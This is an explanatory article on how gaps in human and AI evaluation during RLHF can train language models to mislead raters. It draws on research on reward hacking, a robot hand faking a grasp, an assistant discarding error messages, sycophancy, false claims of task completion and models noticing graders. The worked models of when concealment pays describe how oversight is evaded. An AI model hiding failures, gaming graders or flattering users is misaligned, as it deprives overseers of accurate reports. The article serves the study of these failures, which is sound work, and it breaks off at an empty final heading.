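# How Gaps in Human Evaluation Can Teach Language Models to Mislead Only Where They Are Not Checked

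## How models are trained on approval, and what their raters cannot see

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, then usually on examples of good answers, and then on human raters' judgments of its answers. This last stage is preference training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it trains the model to give answers that raters approve of. Raters can check some kinds of work well but can barely check others. Training penalizes a misleading answer if the rater notices that it is misleading, but rewards it otherwise. Training could therefore, in principle, produce a model that is honest on easily checked tasks and misleading on the rest, even if neither the developers nor the model planned it.

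### From a comparison to a trained model

In the standard procedure, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example the survey takes from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer.

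A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It is often a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

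Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Training sets the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, so if raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the model before this stage, the aim is to maximise

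average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the new model's responses have moved from the old one's, and τ controls how strongly training penalizes that movement. Developers include this penalty partly because, as Liu and colleagues note, a model trained to maximize the score without it may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

People still do some of the rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs. Other developers use no new human judgments in the RLHF stage. In the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), an existing open reward model supplies every reward in that stage. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, an AI judge may score responses against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats that score as only a proxy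 for quality.

Replacing human raters with a model does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the AI grader used in training with a panel of three stronger models. Weak graders gave credit that the panel refused, for instance when a response met only part of a compound criterion. Stronger graders reduced this but could not make up for a rubric that left out important failings. Graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

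### Three rewards for one program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are often all called "reward". One of their tasks, which they later used in a study with human raters, illustrates the difference. A model reads a programming problem and writes a solution in Python.

The true reward is 1 if the program passes every test for that problem and 0 otherwise. Each problem has 34 tests on average, written by people with no time limit. The rater reward is the verdict of a person who has ten minutes and may write and run tests. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, with no large numbers or long strings. The model is trained on the training reward, which is 1 for any program that passes the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule to imitate the raters' habits because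 they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model.

A program that works on small inputs but breaks on large ones has a true reward of 0, a training reward of 1, and probably a rater reward of 1.

The two-test score was a good stand-in for human judgment. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another, while the correlation for the true reward, based on the full set of tests, was only 0.49. A developer who wanted to reproduce human approval would have been right to choose the two-test score, but would also have reproduced the raters' blind spot.

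Reward hacking is getting a high training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and much of it doesn't mislead people. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser that learned to score well on an automatic word-overlap measure by writing barely readable summaries, which anyone who looked at them would reject. Reward hacking misleads raters only when the rater reward also rises above the true reward.

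### Where blind spots come from

A blind spot is a feature of an output, or of its consequences, that affects the output's quality but that the rater cannot or does not detect. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) covers most of the causes, which fall roughly into four groups.

The first is missing information. A ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs-up without having seen the web pages the model read to produce it, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out. They also describe an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the screen. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether something failed out of sight. More time or expertise would not help much, because the evidence is not there to examine. (Their paper builds a formal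 model of a rater in this position.)

The best-known case of this kind predates today's chatbots and comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), written with DeepMind's safety team. A person repeatedly watched two short video clips of a simulated agent and chose the one closer to the goal. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved because they could not judge depth from the flat picture. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. This simple fix improved the evaluators' view of the scene, but it addressed only a blind spot that someone had already noticed.

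Raters may also have too little time to check a response, even when the information they need is easy to find. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a passage from the Guardian in which a worker who rated Google's Gemini models said her limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, sometimes more.

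Raters may also lack the skill to judge an answer, even when they can see all of it and have enough time to read it. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report on guidance for contractors who evaluated Gemini. Earlier guidelines required them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, in coding or mathematics for example. The new guidance allegedly barred them from skipping such prompts.

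Google disputes the role of such ratings. In a statement in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a spokesperson described them as external feedback that helps measure the company's systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". The two Gemini cases are therefore good evidence about raters' working conditions, but not that a particular flaw entered Gemini through its rewards.

The last cause is that some consequences appear only after the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe a shopping assistant whose customer wants an 8K television. None of the three on offer is 8K, but the assistant claims that two of them are. A customer who believes this may leave a high rating, buy one of the two and discover at home that the claim was false. When giving the rating, the customer can only predict how the purchase will turn out, and bases that prediction largely on the assistant's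 own answer.

These causes overlap. If a complete log of an agent's work runs to thousands of lines and nobody reads it, a shortage of time has the same effect as missing information. Better practice could also help with some causes more than others. Casper and colleagues class limited time and partial views as problems that developers could address within RLHF, but tasks too difficult for people to evaluate as a fundamental limit, which developers could fully overcome only by using a method other than RLHF. They say the line between these two categories is not sharp.

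### Misleading without a plan

People often use "deception" for four different things. An error is a wrong output, and it doesn't have to mislead anyone. For example, a program that crashes on its first test misleads nobody. A misleading output leaves the rater believing that the work is better or truer than it is, whatever the cause. Leaving out a failed step can be enough to mislead, even if every statement is true. Lying means asserting something the model represents as false, so calling an output a lie is partly a claim about the model's internal state. Scheming is deliberately deceiving overseers as part of a plan to reach goals the model keeps hidden.

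The terms researchers use can obscure these differences. Wen and colleagues use "unintended" sophistry to mean sophistry that the developers did not intend, without making any claim about what the model intends. Lang and colleagues likewise distinguish deception, as they define it, from deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case of an AI that appears aligned while it plans a takeover.

The categories can also move in different directions within one model, and a single honesty score would hide most of this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than previous models. It was also more likely than recent models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no long-horizon strategic deception.

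A model can develop a habit of misleading without lying or scheming. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training step, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

To see what repeated updates of this kind can do, suppose that on one hard programming problem a model starts out writing a correct program 20% of the time, a wrong program that passes the two simple tests 20% of the time, and a wrong program that fails them 60% of the time. The exact solution to the objective given earlier multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With τ = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's probability by about 7.4 before rescaling, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

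| Kind of program | Before training | Rewarded for passing two simple tests | Rewarded for passing all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Wrong, passes the simple tests | 20% | 42% | 9% |
| Wrong, fails the simple tests | 60% | 17% | 26% |
| Share of wrong programs that pass the simple tests | 25% | 71% | 25% |

Training with the two-test reward increases the share of correct programs, which would please a developer tracking that number. But it also raises the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs approved by a rater who relies on those two tests, from about 25% to about 71%. Training with the full set of tests leaves this rate unchanged. The calculation makes no reference to the rater, to belief or to any goal of the model's. The rate rises because wrong programs that pass the two tests earn the same reward as correct programs, so both become more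 common.

Something similar seems to have happened in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new version before launch appeared to like it.

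Training can produce a model that misleads without a plan, but a given model might still have one. A scheming model could produce the same 71%. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about the model's knowledge and goals, which approval rates do not provide.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry described at the outset is about a context partition, meaning that one model is consistently honest in some recognisable situations and consistently misleading in others. This worry combines three claims.

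1. Training rewards misleading where raters cannot see.
2. Honesty survives where raters can check.
3. The model tells the two situations apart.

In the idealised calculation, the second and third follow from the first. The formula is solved separately for each prompt, so problems with good tests and problems with poor ones don't affect each other. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on one task can carry over to another. Misleading habits learned on poorly checked work might spread to well-checked work, which would make the model worse everywhere and easier to catch. Or honesty learned on well-checked work might spread to work nobody checks. Either could happen even if the reward favours misleading where raters cannot check, and in neither case would the model mislead only there.

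The claim about telling situations apart also has a weak and a strong reading. In the weak reading, the model's behaviour depends on a cue that happens to accompany poor checking, such as the subject or length of the task. In the strong reading, the model represents what its rater can and cannot verify, and would change its behaviour if the rater changed but the task stayed the same. Anthropic screened training episodes for cases in which Mythos 5.1 noted that it was being graded, and found more of them in coding tasks than in environments built for alignment training. These cases are evidence that the model was aware of a grader, but not that it knew which mistakes the grader would miss.

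Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two, though it is often treated as if it did. A finding that raters approve more wrong answers after training gets retold as a finding that models behave well when watched and mislead when unwatched. The robot hand example is easy to misread in the same way. It shows that a reward from evaluators with a poor view can favour a fake grasp. But OpenAI's account describes no test in which the same trained hand grasped properly when evaluators had a good view and faked it when they had a bad one, and supporting the other two claims would take a test of that kind.

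## What theory predicts when raters see only part of the work

Theory predicts fairly precisely what preference training should produce when the raters' blind spot is missing information. Lang and colleagues start with the idealised version of RLHF, in which the rater sees everything the model does, and change only that assumption. Their theorems mostly concern whether training rewards a model for misleading where raters cannot see. The same equations can be used to work out when training stops rewarding it, and what a model would need in order to mislead in some situations but not in others.

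### What the rater sees, believes and rewards

Suppose an assistant is installing software on a user's computer. A state is a complete description of the computer at one moment, and an episode s is the sequence of states from start to finish. Each state has a true reward, and the rewards in an episode add up to its return, G(s). The policy π is the assistant's rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average return of the episodes it produces. Ideal training would find the policy with the highest J.

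The rater sees less than this. An observation function O turns each state into whatever reaches the rater, such as a line in a log file, and different episodes can leave identical logs. The rater therefore has to guess what happened. In the model this guess is a belief B(s′ | o), the probability the rater gives to episode s′ after observing o. It can be any probability distribution, including a badly mistaken one. The rater then values a log at the average return of the episodes that might lie behind it, so every episode has an apparent return as well as a true one:

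G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible episodes s′

J_obs(π) is the average apparent return of policy π.

When comparing two logs, the rater follows the formula given earlier for choosing between two answers, with apparent returns in place of scores. Suppose the developers collect unlimited comparisons and fit a reward model to them, on the usual assumption that the rater saw everything. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in apparent return, so the fitted score equals G_obs plus a constant. Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs instead of J. Here G is the true reward, while G_obs is both the rater reward and the training reward. The argument also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common variant that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

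These assumptions favor RLHF, since the rater has stable values, weighs probabilities correctly and never gets tired. Lang and colleagues expect RLHF to do at least as badly in practice as in their model. A rater also can't always fix the problem by answering differently. In one of their examples, an agent can aim for outcome a, b or c, and no pattern of answers makes c, the best outcome, the clear winner. Outcome c looks identical to b, so the two always get the same score, and aiming for c occasionally produces a by accident. If b and c score higher than a, training selects b, which produces the higher-scoring observation every time. If a scores higher, training selects a.

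### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can overestimate an episode or underestimate it, and the model measures the two errors separately:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over a policy's episodes. In the simplest case, every answer is either right (1) or wrong (0) and the rater is always sure which. E⁺ is then 1 for a wrong answer that the rater approves and 0 otherwise. Dividing Ē⁺ by the share of answers that are wrong gives the false positive rate.

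A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if the rater overestimates it more (higher Ē⁺) and it looks better to the rater (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it less (lower Ē⁻) but it does worse work (lower J). Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The adviser ends up better informed, but the time would have been better spent on planning.

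Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, and π_obs a policy that maximises J_obs but not J. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any episode, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, since at least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

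Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The right-hand side is the amount by which a policy looks better than it is. This amount must be larger for π_obs than for π*, because π_obs looks better than π* but is worse. π_obs must therefore have a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. A higher Ē⁺ combined with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ combined with the lower J is overjustification. The earlier step from the rater's choices to G_obs assumes deterministic observations, and it fails if the same state can produce different observations.

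The theorem applies regardless of how capable the agent is or how mistaken the rater is, as long as the best policy differs from the best-looking one. But it doesn't determine which of the two failures occurs, and overjustification on its own doesn't mislead anyone. The theorem also compares the trained policy with the best possible one, not with the model before training, so it can't by itself predict that training will make a model more misleading.

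Overestimation alone does not show that training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which training selects the best available action even though the rater overrates it, and another in which training selects an inferior action that the rater underrates.

### Hiding an error message

Their main example assigns values to the outcomes of the software assistant's task, which is to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p, which adds 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can add a few characters to the command that discard any error messages, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones.

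A log that shows only the drivers now has two possible explanations. Either the assistant stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a return of −4 − r. Let p_H be the probability that the rater assigns to the hidden failure, which measures how suspicious the rater is. The apparent return of this log is then 1 − p_H(5 + r).

With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the options compare as follows.

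| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average return J | Apparent average return J_obs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and discards any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but training selects discarding them because that looks better. Half of the attempts fail, and each hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2 to the undecided rater. The rater therefore overestimates the value of discarding errors by 1.5, as 4.5 instead of 3, which is a case of deceptive inflation.

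Discarding errors makes a difference only when the installation fails, so the chance of success drops out of the comparison between the two ways of installing. A logged failure is worth −4, and the rater can see that. A hidden failure appears to be worth 1 − p_H(5 + r), which is more than −4 whenever

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so the rater must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before training favours logging. If the rater minds the concealment as much as the failure itself (r = 5), the threshold falls to 50%. Lang and colleagues checked the formula with a simulated rater, varying p_H and r, and the learned policy switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts.

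The assistant chooses its command before the installation has succeeded or failed, so at that point there is no failure to conceal. The derivation also does not require the assistant to know what the rater can see, because discarding errors scores better on average whether or not it knows.

A model can hide information without gaining from it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) informally defines interference as acting so that the human receives a less informative signal about the state. Discarding errors fits that definition at any level of suspicion, but the model gains from it only when p_H is below the threshold.

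Making raters more suspicious does not always fix the problem. Suppose that p = 0.1, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. Stopping leaves a silent log, which a rater with p_H = 0.9 thinks is probably hiding a failure and values at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the likely failure has a true return of −2.5, but to this rater it looks better than stopping and slightly better than discarding errors (−2.86). Training therefore selects it, which is overjustification. When p is above zero but below 1/3, no level of suspicion leads training to the best policy. Discarding errors always looks better than stopping, because it leaves the same silent log when the installation fails and a visible success when it doesn't.

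This analysis assumes that the rater's suspicion stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned about it perfectly, J_obs would equal J. Such a rater would know that an assistant that always tries CUDA and discards errors leaves a silent log only after a failure, so p_H would rise to 1 and hiding errors would no longer help the assistant. They consider such a rater unrealistic, though raters who learn about past concealment might partly correct for it.

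### What a better model of the rater could recover

So far the developers have wrongly assumed that the rater sees everything. If they knew exactly what the rater observes and believes, they could try to infer the true return from the rater's choices.

Theorem 5.2 shows that even unlimited comparisons determine G only up to a constant and a remainder that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the return function that meet two conditions. The change must average to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation, so that it never affects a choice (it lies in the kernel of the belief matrix B). It must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, because the true return has that form. If the only such change is zero, the developers can recover the true return up to a constant.

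In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant discarded errors, so the rater's choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success with errors discarded and subtracting 100 from the value of ordinary success would leave every choice unchanged. A training process that arrived at these altered values would reward the assistant for discarding errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

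In a second, more favorable example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library whose installer by default prints nothing when it succeeds. A log that mentions only Python therefore means that the assistant either installed NumPy successfully or didn't try. The developers can work out the value of not trying from other episodes, which contain the same kinds of state and leave unambiguous logs. Since the rater's value for this log is an average over the two possibilities, they can then work out the value of a successful installation.

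Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that takes the rater's belief into account, using a simulated rater in four cases.

| Task and chance of success | What the rater believes about a silent log | Standard RLHF selects | Belief-aware RLHF selects | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install, discard errors | Install, discard errors | Install, log errors |
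| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Install, log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Stop | Install, default log | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install, detailed log | Install, default log | Install, default log |

The third row is perhaps the clearest case of deceptive inflation. The assistant doesn't try to install NumPy, and a trusting rater values the result at 5.5 when it is worth 1. In the fourth row, a distrustful rater leads the assistant to produce a long log that the user doesn't want.

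Taking the rater's beliefs into account repaired three of the four cases, but the theory explains only the two NumPy repairs. Both CUDA cases still contain ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the successful repair to luck. Conditions were also close to ideal, since the training process had the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities and beliefs. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return when there is no ambiguity. But if ambiguity remains, a return function that fits all the rater's choices can lead to a policy even worse than the one standard RLHF selects.

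Nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore replaces whole episodes with features, such as whether a proof is correct. A belief becomes a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, and the apparent return is the sum of these strengths, weighted by how much the rater cares about each feature. This version also covers raters who lack skill, such as someone who reads every line of a proof and is still wrong about whether it is correct. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, taken over all observations, span every combination of features that can occur. Nobody has a list of a real rater's features either, so Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to approximate them, but they don't test the idea.

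### Where misleading stops paying

The equations also give a condition under which the model should remain honest. If an episode's observation could not have come from any other episode, and the rater correctly infers which episode occurred, then B(s | O(s)) = 1. The sum that defines G_obs then has a single term, so G_obs(s) = G(s) and both errors are zero. If this holds for every episode that could occur on a task, the training reward on that task is the true reward, and the model gains nothing by misleading the rater.

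Complete evidence is not enough for this, because the rater must also interpret it correctly, as the example of the proof shows. The rater's judgment must also carry enough weight in the reward. The theoretical model assumes that it does, and this assumption is easier to examine with a different theory.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. In the paper's model, an AI agent divides a limited budget of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. Each aspect has a true importance w, and each evaluated aspect also has a reward weight r. The agent behaves as if an evaluated aspect mattered λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)w. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the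 evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives the agent's behaviour.

Uncovered aspects therefore get too little effort. For example, suppose two aspects are equally important but only one is covered, with w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent should split its effort equally, but it puts 80% into the covered aspect and 20% into the other.

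Wang and Huang also show that a covered aspect gets too little effort if its reward weight is too low. Raters might notice every exaggeration and still barely mark it down, in which case checking would not protect honesty. Their model also differs from that of the software assistant in having a shared budget, so raising the reward for checked quality draws effort away from unchecked quality.

They describe the distortion as structural rather than a bug that developers could correct. That claim depends on λ staying above zero, and the size of the distortion depends on how far above zero it is. One has to estimate λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. Neglect is also not quite the same as misleading, because careless work misleads a rater only if it passes for careful work.

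The same paper argues that coverage will shrink as agents get more tools, because tools interact in pairs and each pair can go wrong in its own way. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and forty tools form 780. If every pair matters and developers can run five checks per tool, the checks would cover 50 of 55 aspects of quality with ten tools, but only 200 of 820 with forty. This count treats all aspects as equally important, so it is better evidence that unchecked aspects will multiply than that the damage will grow at the same rate.

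### One model in two contexts

Raters can check only some of a real model's work. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate what training might do with a mixture of checkable and uncheckable work.

Suppose the model has failed at a task and has to report on it. Admitting the failure earns a reward of 0.2. A misleading report earns 1 if it passes and −1 if the rater catches it, which happens with probability d. The expected reward for misleading is (1 − d) − d, or 1 − 2d, which exceeds 0.2 when d is below 0.4.

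*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) studies a similar trade-off for AI agents that face audits. Suppose a false report gains V if it passes and loses L if an auditor detects it, and false and true reports take equal effort to produce. Lying then stops being the better choice once the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L). With V = L = 1, this threshold is 0.5, and the small reward for admitting failure lowers it to 0.4. Honesty can therefore be the better choice even when auditors miss many false reports.

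Suppose that d is 0.1 on hard-to-check tasks and 0.9 on easily checked ones, that the model misleads 10% of the time on both before training, and that the weight τ on the KL penalty is 0.5. The formula used earlier for the programming problem, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full, gives the optimum. On hard-to-check tasks, the reward for misleading is 0.6 higher than for honesty, so the odds of misleading rise from 1:9 by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. On easily checked tasks, the reward for misleading is 1.0 lower, so the odds fall by a factor of about 7.4.

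| | Hard-to-check tasks | Easily checked tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of detection | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected payoff from misleading | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Payoff from admitting failure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rate of misleading before training | 10% | 10% |
| Rate of misleading at the optimum | 27% | 1.5% |

A developer who tested the model only on easily checked tasks would see misleading reports fall from 10% to 1.5% and might reasonably conclude that training had made it more honest. The difference between easily checked and hard-to-check tasks depends heavily on the penalty. With τ = 0.1, the model would mislead about 98% of the time on hard-to-check tasks and almost never on the others. The starting rate matters too, because training multiplies the original model's probabilities and so can't produce a behaviour that model never shows.

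The chance of detection may depend on what the model reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines models that report how much each factor influenced an answer, when those reports affect which factors a verifier audits. A model can then avoid an audit of a factor by reporting that the factor had no influence. Spreading just 10% of the audits evenly, whatever the model reported, made truthful reporting more rewarding than complete suppression in almost all the instances tested. The comparison did not include slight understatement, which might still benefit the model.

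The table also assumes that the model can treat the two kinds of task differently. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the formula applies to each prompt separately, but this helps only if the model can detect a difference between the prompts. If hard-to-check and easily checked tasks look the same to the model, it must mislead at the same rate on both. When a fraction h of the training tasks are hard to check, misleading earns 0.8h − 0.8(1 − h) on average, which exceeds 0.2 only if h is above 62.5%. Without a KL penalty, the model would switch from never misleading to always misleading at that point. With the penalty, the change is gradual, and at h = 50% the model would mislead about 7% of the time on both kinds of task.

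An imperfect cue can still produce a partition. Suppose half of the tasks are hard to check, and some feature of the prompt, such as its length, correctly indicates a task's kind 80% of the time. With τ = 0.5, the optimal policy misleads about 14% of the time on hard-to-check tasks and 5.5% on easily checked ones. With a perfect cue, the partition is much stronger, at 27% and 1.5%.

Lang and colleagues build such a cue into their model by letting the agent see the complete state while the rater sees only part of it, so their theorem cannot show that a language model would find one. Experiments have to settle whether training finds a cue when only a small minority of users can be fooled. Theories of how traits spread in training bear on whether a network that has found one would keep its behavior on unchecked tasks from spreading to checked ones. But if nothing the model can read separates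 the tasks where d is 0.1 from those where it is 0.9, these rewards cannot produce a partition, however long training continues.

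## Measurements of what human and AI raters miss

The detection rates in the last worked example were hypothetical. To measure real ones, researchers usually plant a flaw in a piece of work, or establish the correct verdict in advance, and then count how often ordinary raters catch the flaw or reach that verdict. The results mostly support the premise that rater error is uneven and grows with difficulty, although what counts as difficult depends heavily on who is rating. Rater errors give a model an opportunity to mislead, but training may not produce a model that exploits it.

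### Flaws that careful reviewers miss

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid reviewers to list every fault they could find in a short summary of one aspect of a longer text. Some summaries contained a flaw that another worker had planted and tried to make hard to detect. The reviewers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Without help, they found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Reviewers who also saw eight critiques written by an AI model found it 45% of the time, and the share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid barely changed (71%, against 73% without help). Some of the misses may have occurred because reviewers were also told to read only as much of the text as necessary.

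A rise from 27% to 45% would cross the 40% threshold in the worked example, above which honesty was the better strategy. The example used invented payoffs, so this doesn't mean that critiques would make honesty the better strategy in practice.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers on code instead of summaries. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

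Neither of the study's two sets of bugs gives a miss rate for the errors that models make naturally. Contractors planted the bugs in the first set and had to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries, which made these bugs unusually subtle. The second set contains natural bugs that a rater had already caught, so it excludes any that raters missed.

In a third test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it raised a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who saw no critique lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the gap probably exaggerates how much critiques help. The test still gives fairly direct evidence that raters missed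 mistakes in real training data.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to build such critics into its rating process. It also warned that trainers sometimes make mistakes after reading about bugs the critic invented. The tests used short answers with errors in one place, so they are weak evidence about reviewing an agent's changes to a whole code base.

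### Confident wording and harder questions

Raters also judge the truth of an answer partly by its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and had crowdworkers mark errors in the answers. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers underreported factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

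In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs and another group gave overall scores. Refusals to answer lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. This resembles the case in Wang and Huang's model where raters notice a fault but it carries too little weight in the reward.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how difficulty affects raters' preference for truthful answers. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels by the probability Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they wrote a sycophantic answer that argued persuasively for the user's mistaken belief and a truthful answer that corrected it and explained why. The reward model from Claude 2's training usually preferred the truthful answer, but at the hardest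 level it preferred the sycophantic one for 45% of the misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each pair. They preferred the truthful answers overall, but less reliably at harder levels.

The truth still wins on most questions, but on the other 45% the reward would favour the false answer. When the same reward model chose among 4,096 responses from a model told to deceive, it picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. Always picking a truthful response when one was available would have reduced that to about 25%.

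The trend with difficulty is less certain than these numbers. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so most of the levels differ very little. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their "misconceptions" may be true. True ones would tend to fall in the hardest levels, because Claude 2 would probably give them a higher probability, and raters who agreed with them would be right.

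They also analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. This explanation for flattery has held up only partly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited it on three preference datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the broad claim that human preferences teach flattery. The remaining pressure to agree varies with the subject, the user and the rating procedure, which fits the premise of uneven error better.

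### Training for correctness can also make checking harder

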